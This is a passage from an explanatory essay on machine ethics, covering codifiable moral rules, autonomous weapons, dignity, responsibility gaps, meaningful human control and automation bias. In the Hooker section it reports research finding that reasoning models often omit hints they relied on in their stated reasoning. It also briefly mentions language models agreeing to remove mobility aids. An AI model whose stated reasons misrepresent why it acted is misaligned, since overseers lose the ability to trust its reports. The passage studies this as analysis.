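Purves and his co-authors allow that other considerations could outweigh this reason, for example if the weapon made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

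### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Respected philosophers have defended the claim that nobody can write moral judgement down. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will sometimes seem wrong. Following Aristotle, he thought that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all, because the same fact can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. Reminding a patient about her pills is helpful when she has forgotten them, but doing so in front of her guests may humiliate her.

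GenEth's driving principle would let the car pull back a driver who swerves to avoid a cyclist. This is the kind of failure McDowell would expect. An ethicist could correct the principle by adding that case, but McDowell would expect the corrected version to fail in another.

Incomplete ethical rules can be good enough for a robot with a small job, such as deciding when to repeat a reminder, but they become less adequate as its range of tasks grows. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements.

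The premise that a machine needs written rules is weaker. The philosopher John Danaher notes in a blog post, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), that Purves and his co-authors spend little time defending it. A programmer can instead give a machine many sample cases and a method for generalising from them, without stating any moral principle. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point about the board game Go, which programs have learned to play expertly even though people struggle to spell out how.

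In Go, unlike in ethics, everyone can see who won. A Go program can therefore play against itself millions of times and learn from the results, whereas a program that learns ethics has to rely on people's judgments of what is right, including their prejudiced ones. Still, Go shows that machines can acquire a skill that nobody can put into words.

If a trained network counts as a set of rules, because it is a very long list of numbers with instructions for combining them, then the claim that nobody can write moral judgement down means that no computation of any size could match a wise person's judgement. That is a much stronger claim than McDowell and Dancy defend, since they argue only against principles that people could state and apply. Purves and his co-authors also rely on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the intuitive knowledge behind human decisions.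 But computers have since learned to recognise faces, a piece of intuitive knowledge that programmers never managed to write out by hand. The argument therefore works only if "rules" has a broad meaning in its first premise and a narrow one in its second.

Learning from examples does not guarantee good judgement, since the language models that learned this way agreed to take away people's mobility aids. It also creates a problem for the Andersons, who require a robot to justify its decisions. A robot that has learned its judgement from examples usually cannot do this, and one that follows a short, explicit principle is open to McDowell's argument.

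Even if machines cannot exercise moral judgement, they might make fewer mistakes overall, because some mistakes are about facts, such as taking a farmer for a soldier, and others are about timing. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often misreads the situation, so he picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time. An autonomous weapon with no moral judgement does so 5 percent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier picks 200 wrong targets and the weapon 50. It would be hard to tell the families of the extra 150 victims that the soldier was the better choice because he understood ethics. These figures are invented, and no real weapon has been shown to do so well, but Purves and his co-authors partly concede the point. Their case then depends mainly on the argument about reasons.

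### The soldier who kills lawfully for bad reasons

Purves and his co-authors describe a racist soldier to show that reasons matter. He volunteers for a just war, perhaps one of self-defence, because he hates the enemy and wants to kill them. He obeys all the laws of war and kills only people he is allowed to kill. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, summarises this case and a second one, about a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by killing. Purves and his co-authors expect us to think it would be wrong to send either man into battle. The sociopath shows that a soldier can be objectionable just for lacking good motives, which an autonomous weapon also lacks.

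Most people would probably agree about the racist soldier, but there are other explanations for their reaction. He hates the people he is fighting, so it is hard to believe that he will still obey the rules when he is guarding prisoners and nobody is watching. The example stipulates that he will, but people may still react as if he might not. An army that knowingly recruits such men also seems to endorse their hatred. Neither concern applies to a machine, because a machine doesn't hate anyone.

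Now suppose that his racism comes to light only after the war, and that any other soldier in his place would have killed the same people. We would think much worse of him, but it is less clear that each person he killed suffered a further wrong. John Stuart Mill made this distinction when he wrote that someone who saves another from drowning does what is right even if he only hopes to be paid. Motives matter when we judge a person, but they may not change whether the act was permissible. Christian writers on just war, from Augustine onwards, did care about the soldier's state of mind, so Purves and his co-authors have a long tradition behind them, though it concerns what makes a good soldier as well as what soldiers may do.

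In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge an awkward consequence of the comparison. Because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, concern about motives would favour replacing soldiers with machines if most soldiers killed from evil motives. Young (2022) goes further in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* He thinks that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reasons are morally preferable to regular troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Only ideal troops would be better in this respect.

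Young's conclusion depends on how bad the wrong reasons are. Suppose that killing for the right reasons scores 1, killing for no reason, as a machine would, scores 0, and killing for the wrong reasons scores −*w*. If 80 percent of soldiers act for the right reasons and the rest for the wrong ones, the average soldier scores 0.8 − 0.2*w*. This is lower than the machine's 0 only if *w* is more than 4, which means that bad motives count more than four times as heavily as good ones. Someone who finds hatred appalling could accept that, but it is a strong assumption, and nobody knows the real percentages.

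### Whether tools need reasons

People accept that a rifle does not act for reasons, because the soldier who fires it supplies them. An autonomous weapon might be no different if an officer with good reasons decides to use it. *A case for “killer robots”* reports a reply along these lines by the philosopher Susanne Burri. She says that such weapons do not need to be capable of sophisticated moral reasoning, as long as a conscientious commander uses them only where they can recognise the conditions that make an attack permissible. At sea, for example, a weapon might need only to distinguish incoming missiles from everything else.

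Skerker and colleagues answer that a soldier who fires a gun chooses the target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after the soldier has finished deciding. An officer has a reason for sending the weapon into a valley, but nobody has a reason for killing the particular man it targets there. This distinguishes autonomous weapons from rifles, but much less clearly from artillery, because a gun crew that shells a position often has no idea who is there.

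Land mines are an even harder case. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. Purves and his co-authors accept that a mine able to tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill. They add that it might still be the better weapon overall. But it is hard to believe that the ability to spare children makes a mine worse in any respect that matters much.

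### Feeling and having something at stake

Other philosophers say that a machine cannot be a moral agent because it feels nothing and has nothing to lose. Carissa Véliz, in *Moral Zombies* (2021), compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but have no experiences. She argues that a being that has never felt pain does not really understand what it means to inflict it. Amanda Sharkey stresses that robots are not living creatures, and that human concern for others is rooted in our bodies and attachments. Robert Sparrow, in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), adds that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who has to live with the choice afterwards. A doctor who lets one patient die to save another may feel remorse for years, while a machine making the same choice would feel none.

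These are plausible descriptions of today's robots. To conclude from them that robots should not make decisions, we must also assume that only a moral agent may do so. That assumption is hard to defend. Hospitals in several countries use formulas to decide who should be offered a donated liver first, partly because a doctor's sympathies might favour a patient she knows. Doctors designed these formulas, and a surgeon can still turn down an unsuitable organ, but a formula without feelings ranks the patients each time.

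Feelings might also be necessary for making good decisions. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, think it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. A nurse often notices a patient's fear because it affects her own feelings. A robot that misses the fear will treat the patient badly, and tests can reveal the problem. If the robot detects fear equally well from the patient's voice and face, its lack of empathy makes no difference to what it does.

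This is roughly why Moor suggests that working equivalents of consciousness, intentions and free will may be enough, even if machines never have the real things. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* applies a similar idea to blame. Military robots that have to tell friend from foe will sometimes make mistakes, so they should be able to interpret people's blame and respond appropriately. If a robot became more cautious after people blamed it for an attack, the blame would have changed its behavior in some of the ways that guilt changes a soldier's.

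A man whose brother has been killed may want the killer to be sorry, and more cautious targeting is no substitute for that. Skerker and colleagues imagine a weapon that behaves just as a responsible person would, but they deny that it could recognise a moral rule as moral, rather than as one more rule like those for matching shirts and ties. However, if the weapon really did behave as a responsible person would in every situation, this failure would not affect who lives or dies.

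### Hooker's case that autonomous machines are ethical

The philosophers considered so far mostly assume that acting for reasons requires a mind like ours. John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University disagrees, and reaches a startling conclusion. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, a paper he later published in a version with Tae Wan Kim, argues as follows:

1. Behaviour counts as action only if we can reasonably explain it by coherent reasons that the agent had, as well as by physical causes. A mosquito's bite and a person's hiccup have causes but no such reasons.
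2. If certain reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for every agent to whom they apply.
3. Unethical behaviour fails this test. Someone who lies because it is convenient has to accept that everyone may lie when it is convenient. But then nobody would believe the lies, and lying would achieve nothing.
4. So the reasons for unethical behaviour are incoherent, and it is not really action.
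5. An autonomous agent is one that acts in this sense, so a truly autonomous machine is ethical.

Hooker gives the example of a household robot that has not done the dishes. When he asks why, it says that its joints are starting to rust, that its mechanic found the problem at a check-up, and that it should stay away from water until it has a protective coating. Hooker thinks that if he can routinely have such conversations with the robot, he can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if it has no emotions and he knows its program well enough to predict what it will do.

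Hooker uses "autonomous" to mean much more than able to work unattended. In this sense, a Roomba is not autonomous, and neither is a burglar while he is stealing. The claim about the burglar is the weakest part of the argument, because a burglar who wants money, knows the owners are away and breaks a window seems to act for reasons that anyone can follow. Hooker can insist that the burglar is not truly acting, but the burglary still does harm. Similarly, the proof that an autonomous machine must be ethical does not make any particular machine safe, because a machine that turned out to be vicious would not count as autonomous.

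The test also depends on identifying the machine's real reasons. "I lie when it is convenient" fails, but Hooker argues that lying to the authorities to protect a refugee passes, because the refugee would stay hidden even if everyone did the same and the authorities stopped believing such lies. A machine that could describe its reasons in any way might make almost any lie sound like the refugee's case. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) shows that this problem arises in practice. The researchers put hints into test questions and checked how often two language models mentioned the hints they used in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models may do better, but a robot's story about rust is not evidence of agency if it has nothing to do with why the robot left the dishes.

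Hooker gives a good reason to think that machines might be able to act for reasons. People explain one another's behaviour by reasons every day without checking for consciousness, and if a machine's stated reasons reliably predicted its behaviour, there would be some grounds for explaining its behaviour the same way. But Hooker thinks that people would then owe the machine respect, so its owner could not throw it away when a newer model came out, or lock it in a closet during his holidays if it was behaving properly. Madock describes a similar problem with military robots. Armies want robots because they can send them into danger without treating them as they would treat soldiers. A robot capable of moral reasoning at a human level would deserve the same consideration as a soldier, so armies would gain little by sending the robot instead.

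### Whether a machine's decision violates the victim's dignity

The dignity objection holds that a victim suffers a wrong in addition to her death if the decision to kill her comes from something that cannot grasp what her life is worth. Its several versions rest on different grounds.

The simplest version of the argument is that whoever decides about a life must understand its value. Human Rights Watch makes this argument in its 2025 report and also objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data. According to Skerker and colleagues, a mature person with this understanding knows that she will die, cares about her own plans and relationships, and realises that other people's matter to them in the same way. Because a machine has no life of its own, they consider it less able to reach this understanding than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

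Skerker and colleagues combine this with the claim that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can have moral duties in return. On their view, an officer cannot pass this permission on to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. Soldiers never literally agree to this, and Skerker and colleagues say only that we can model them as agreeing. But if we are imagining what soldiers would accept, many might prefer a weapon that recognised a surrender more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old does. One of the three researchers admits to not feeling that it is worse to be killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

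Sparrow's version is about the relationship between attacker and target. *Robots and respect* (2016) builds on Thomas Nagel's view that even enemies must treat each other as persons, so an attack must respond to something about the target himself, such as his being a combatant. Sparrow argues that a robot cannot have this relationship with anyone. However, if the robot is only a tool, the officer who launched it is the attacker, and the relationship holds between two people, as it does with a missile. If the robot is enough of an agent to interrupt that relationship, it may also be able to recognise its target as a person. Skerker and colleagues report that Sparrow acknowledges this difficulty.

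He also argues, more modestly, that what counts as respect depends partly on shared social understandings. Spitting on a corpse hurts nobody, yet it is an insult because everyone takes it as one. Widespread revulsion at killer robots suggests that people see being killed by one as a similar insult. This is a real reason not to use them, but it would disappear if attitudes changed.

Madock tries to refute both the argument from respect and the argument from reasons by imagining a war that countries agree to fight only with robots, in an area without civilians. He thinks this war must be permissible because nobody dies, even though the robots still don't show respect or act for reasons. His example counts against the view that using such robots is wrong in itself. But the two arguments object to how robots kill people, and nobody in Madock's war is in danger, so their defenders can agree that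 it is permissible and keep their objections.

### A weapon, a car and a pair of failed brakes

Three cases help separate the versions. An autonomous weapon correctly identifies an enemy soldier and kills him. A driverless car's path is suddenly blocked, and it swerves to avoid three people and kills a pedestrian. An ordinary car's brakes fail, and it kills a pedestrian.

| Why the decision might violate dignity | Weapon | Driverless car | Failed brakes |
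|---|---|---|---|
| The decider cannot understand the value of a life | yes | yes | no decision |
| Soldiers gave up their right only to beings with duties | yes | does not apply | does not apply |
| The attacker does not relate to the victim as a person | yes, if the robot is the attacker | no attack | no attack |
| People regard such a death as degrading | probably, at present | less clearly | no |

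Worn brakes understand nothing about the person they fail to protect, but nobody thinks they insult her when she dies. So a machine's lack of understanding is objectionable only when the machine makes a decision. This puts driverless cars in the same group as autonomous weapons, which seems too harsh. A human driver with half a second to react would not be thinking about the value of anyone's life either. If her reflex is acceptable because she understands that value at calmer moments, it is hard to see why the understanding of the car's engineers should not count too, since they had months to consider what the car should do.

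The versions of the argument based on attack and social meaning are more plausible when applied to the car, because the weapon is meant to kill the person it selects, while the car is meant to reach its destination without hitting anyone. However, these versions do not clearly apply to every autonomous weapon, since one that destroys incoming missiles attacks no person.

Peter Asaro, whom Skerker and colleagues quote, makes a related point about law that seems stronger than any of these. He thinks due process includes a right to question the rules, to ask whether they suit one's own case, and to appeal to a human who can understand the answer. A prisoner seeking parole can use that right, and so can a patient who wants to explain why she has refused her pill. The pedestrian cannot, because there is no time to hear her, even when the driver is human.

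### How much delegation these arguments rule out

A ban on all delegation to machines follows only from the claim that moral agents must make every ethically consequential decision. That claim would also rule out formulas for allocating donor livers and automated pill reminders, which is a good reason to reject it.

The argument about rules is narrower. It counts against giving a machine with a few fixed principles an open-ended job in which an unforeseen case could kill someone. It does not apply to machines with small, well-understood jobs, and a machine that learns from examples has to be judged by its record. Asaro's argument for a right to be heard also rules out delegating decisions that the affected person could contest while there is still time for someone to listen. The arguments about dignity give some reason not to delegate killing in war, but they probably could not justify letting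 more people die.

The argument that a machine cannot act for the right reasons mainly shows that it deserves no praise. A care robot that calls the nurse at the right moment has not been kind, but the patient still gets a nurse. Reasons matter more when they are part of what someone needs. An apology from something that cannot be sorry is worthless, and a dying man who wants company wants somebody to care that he is dying. A robot can fetch him water or ring his daughter, but it deceives him if it says it will miss him.

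## Who is responsible, and how much human control is needed

If a care robot deserves no praise for calling the nurse, it also deserves no blame for failing to. Suppose it fails to call and the patient dies. The patient's family will want to know who is responsible, but some philosophers think nobody may be responsible when certain machines fail.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that machines that learn will create such gaps. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who has control. Somebody who burns down her house with a normal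 candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

Machines that keep learning after they are sold upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. An engineer could not have found it by inspecting the robot's neural network either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

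The best-known version of the argument is about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise the army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives have nobody to ask why they died.
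2. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influence what the weapon attacks but do not determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
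5. So an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow's argument concerns future machines that act on goals and beliefs they have partly formed themselves. He compares them to child soldiers, who make real choices but don't understand them well enough to deserve punishment. He doesn't apply the argument to the weapons that people called autonomous in 2007, which he thinks were like long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

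### Whether the manufacturer can escape blame

The step about programmers is weaker than it looks, because people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing the details. The maker of the robot pet could not have predicted the gallop, but it could have predicted that a robot running around a flat might hit a child, and it could have limited the robot's speed whatever it learned. Matthias admits in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers. He also says that statistics don't help, since knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But a company deciding whether to sell a lift needs to know its failure rate, and can be blamed for ignoring it.

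The comparison with parents also fails. Parents stop being responsible for their children largely because the children become responsible for themselves, which robots don't. Unlike a parent, a manufacturer designs its robots and may sell thousands of copies of them. It can also switch off learning before it sells a robot, or test each update before the robots receive it.

Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, suggest that a robot is more responsible for its mistakes when it has learned its rules from experience. They discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks. Many people blamed Tay, although Alaieri and Vellino agree that it did not intend to offend anyone. Microsoft accepted responsibility for failing to foresee the abuse. This seems a better result than blaming Tay, which would have changed nothing, because it gave Microsoft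 a reason to be more careful with its next chatbot.

### Whether the commander can escape it

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control, but thinks that Sparrow and Matthias look for control over the wrong thing. He says that a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which she gives an order, and would not happen in those where she doesn't. By this definition, a commander who sends a drone on patrol controls whether there is a risk of its bombing the wrong people, though not whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers.

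Suppose she knows that the drone misidentifies one target in 200, and she expects it to attack 40 targets. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent. She cannot know which attack, if any, will go wrong, but she chose to take that risk. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two people at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

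Unlike the killer, the commander did not want anyone dead, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends out a team in dangerous conditions and loses a ranger as well as the injured climber. She has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise, even if the decision was right and she deserves no blame. This is persuasive, but Sparrow is still partly right, because if the commander's risk was reasonable, nobody is to blame for the attack, even though she can answer for it.

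The comparison with child soldiers also counts against Sparrow's argument. When children commit atrocities, people blame the adults who armed them. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. An officer who knowingly sent out a weapon that might massacre prisoners would seem to be similarly to blame.

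Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, makes the same point with the example of an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. Nyholm thinks that today's automated cars and military robots are in the child's position, because they pursue goals that people gave them, under the authority of people who can stop or modify them. The hard question is therefore which people are responsible. To answer it, he suggests asking who can stop the robot, who can best observe it, whose preferences it follows and who understands roughly how it works. He allows that there could be a gap in responsibility if people lost control of a robot entirely.

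Armies may be better placed than most organisations to answer these questions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different ranks. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) adds that machines can record the information they used and the options they rejected, whereas soldiers under fire often remember badly. Such a record would help investigators only if the army kept it and let them see it.

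These replies leave a smaller gap in responsibility than the one Sparrow describes. If the designers tested the machine properly, the commander used it sensibly and it still killed the wrong people, it may be that nobody deserves blame, but that is also true of many ordinary accidents.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility" covers several things, and that a machine can undermine one of them without affecting the rest. Here are their four gaps, each with an example from care work and a remedy that might suit it:

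| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | someone who deserves blame | five companies contribute to a fatal error that none of them could foresee | a law or contract that gives each company definite duties |
| Moral accountability | someone who can explain a decision to the person it affects | a nurse cannot tell a patient why the robot reported her | a robot that records its reasons in plain language |
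| Public accountability | officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | a city uses care robots whose maker keeps the rules secret | disclosure as a condition of purchase |
| Active responsibility | people who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | engineers measure only how many pills patients take | time and rewards for engineers who look for hazards |

Blame was already hard to assign before machines could learn. In large bureaucracies and companies, so many people contribute to a decision that each has an excuse, which political theorists call "the problem of many hands". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that AI makes this worse by adding more parties and software that nobody can explain. They are sceptical of any single solution, such as more explainable software or stricter liability. For instance, a court can make a company pay a patient's family even if nobody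 can explain to them why the robot did not call the nurse.

### Compensation, and gaps worth accepting

Compensation does not require blame. Matthias points out that society bears the cost when a remotely controlled rover falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm and its operator could not have prevented it. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that everyone who uses a self-driving car pay a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all create the same kind of risk and only luck determines whose car hits somebody.

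The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that people who work on ethics and policy tend to underestimate how much existing rules such as product liability cover. The European Union has extended those rules. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. The maker of the galloping pet might therefore have to pay even though nobody programmed the gallop. But a robot that is as safe as people are entitled to expect may still make a fatal mistake without being defective, and then the family could get nothing unless there is insurance.

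Money does not satisfy everyone, and Danaher, whom Nyholm discusses, expects a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a death but there is no suitable person to punish. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), he considers whether existing legal doctrines could close the gap. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that a gap can sometimes be welcome, because it spares people from making, and living with, choices in which every option is terrible.

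A responsibility gap is also sometimes worth accepting in return for a benefit. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people. Nobody has done anything wrong when this happens, but it would be strange to withdraw the program just for that reason, because some people with cancer would then get no diagnosis at all. The people who run it should still follow up every positive result, compensate those it harms and correct the faults they find. The gap is much easier to accept when they do.

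### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes the opposite happens, and blame falls on somebody who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the technology and its maker. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame although their control panel had misled them about a stuck valve.

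Uber's fatal crash in Arizona is a more recent example. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
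|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software kept switching between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a planned one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, the car sounded an alarm and it began to slow down |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took hold of the steering wheel |

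The car was going about 44 mph when it detected her, and a car at that speed can stop in roughly three seconds on a dry road. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had added the delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

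The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to make up for these weaknesses. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for its poor safety culture and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when they monitor automation. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one.

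Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez does not fit Elish's idea perfectly, because she had some control. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But the distribution of blame does fit. Uber chose the software, the delay and the staffing, yet the state prosecuted only Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch the road for hours while almost nothing happened.

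Elish draws on a few well-chosen accidents, so her evidence doesn't show how common the pattern is. There are exceptions. In February 2016, a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. But *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), an experimental study by Awad and colleagues, supports her. It described crashes in which a person and a machine shared the driving and both made an error, and participants tended to blame the person more. Companies may encourage this. Nyholm reports that after a fatal crash in May 2016 involving its Autopilot system, Tesla stressed that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm's bank robbery analogy could lead to the same verdict unless we also ask about time and information.

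### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control in 2018 that tries to avoid this result. It has two conditions, and a system is under meaningful human control if it meets both:

- **Tracking**: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
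- **Tracing**: people can trace what the system does to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can and cannot do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

The tracking condition requires that the robot act differently when the reasons are different. For example, it should respond differently to a patient who refuses a pill after thinking it over than to one who refuses while delirious. The Andersons' Nao robot partly meets this condition, because its choices vary with the harm that the doctor expects from a missed dose. It fails if the patient develops a fever after the doctor has entered the estimates. It would fail more seriously if the manufacturer had made it report every refusal in order to sell the care home a monitoring service, because it would then be following a reason that should not count.

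To meet the tracing condition, the care home needs someone who understands the robot's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for what it does. A night nurse on the rota does not qualify if nobody has told her that the robot often mistakes confusion for consent. An engineer at the factory who knows about this weakness might qualify, unless she does not consider herself responsible for what happens in care homes. The home could satisfy the condition by training the nurse, telling her what she is responsible for, and giving her the power to change the robot's settings. Putting her name on a form without that training and power would make her a crumple zone, meaning a person who is blamed for failures she had little control over.

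Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robot, so it could work alone all night and still be under meaningful human control. A nurse who clicks "approve" on two hundred alerts an hour, however, might have no meaningful control. Distinguishing these cases is the account's main advantage over rules that only require a human in the loop.

The main weakness of the tracking account is that it does not say how much tracking is enough. No robot or nurse responds to every relevant reason, and people disagree about which reasons are relevant, as they did about the fourth glass of wine. Himmelreich avoids this problem by requiring less for control: the outcome must only depend on the commander's order. But a commander could have that kind of control over a completely indiscriminate weapon, so it does little to show that the weapon is fit for use, though it helps identify who must answer for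 the outcome.

### Whether a human supervisor improves decisions

Matthias observes that a person cannot properly supervise a machine that has better information than she does or handles too many things too quickly. He adds that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis from the cancer program, nobody would need the program. Sparrow expects armies to remove human approval eventually, because it slows a weapon down and relies on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

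Even with enough time, people tend to trust the machine too much. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists on breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, and only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients than in an experiment, but they would also be busier.

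The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

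The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on the people's results by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed the people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's by 0.54, probably because people who are better at a task can also tell when to ignore the machine. Teams also lost the most on tasks that involved making a decision, which is what a robot's supervisor does. In most of these experiments, though, people made every decision with the AI's advice. A supervisor who steps in only occasionally might do better or worse.

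The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before language models were in wide use. Later results are mixed:

- In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who could not scored 74, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.
- In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, whose results appeared in 2025, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings.
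- Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun to use AI in examinations of the bowel. When they worked without it, the share of patients in whom they found growths had fallen from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of this, but it suggests that people can lose the skills they would need to correct a machine.

The Swedish trial succeeded by giving people and software different jobs, instead of asking a person to check whatever the machine did.

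A human supervisor reduces a robot's errors only if she catches more mistakes than she adds. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. Its supervisor catches 12 of these but also overrules 1 percent of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 10 new mistakes. The total falls from 20 to about 18. If she catches only 8, it rises to about 22. As the robot improves, it becomes harder for her to help, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions she might overrule.

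### Surgical robots that work alone

Surgery is a good test of supervision because an expert is already in the room. A 2024 review of 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration since 2015 found that 86 percent only assist the surgeon. Just 6 percent could plan a step and carry it out under supervision.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University went further in 2025 with SRT-H, a system that performed the part of a gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery. It uses two AI models trained on recordings of people doing the work. One uses camera images to choose the next step and gives it as an instruction in ordinary language. The other turns that instruction into movements of the robot's arms. A surgeon can correct the robot by voice, for example by telling it to move an arm to the left. In the main test, the robot completed all 17 tasks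 on each of eight pig gallbladders without help, though it took longer than a surgeon would have.

Eight successes in eight operations is impressive but is weak evidence of safety. A robot that failed in 31 percent of operations would have about a 5 percent chance of eight successes in a row (0.69⁸). Human surgeons damage the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, so a robot would have to complete about 1,000 operations without such an injury before we could be reasonably confident that its rate was no higher. The gallbladders also came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

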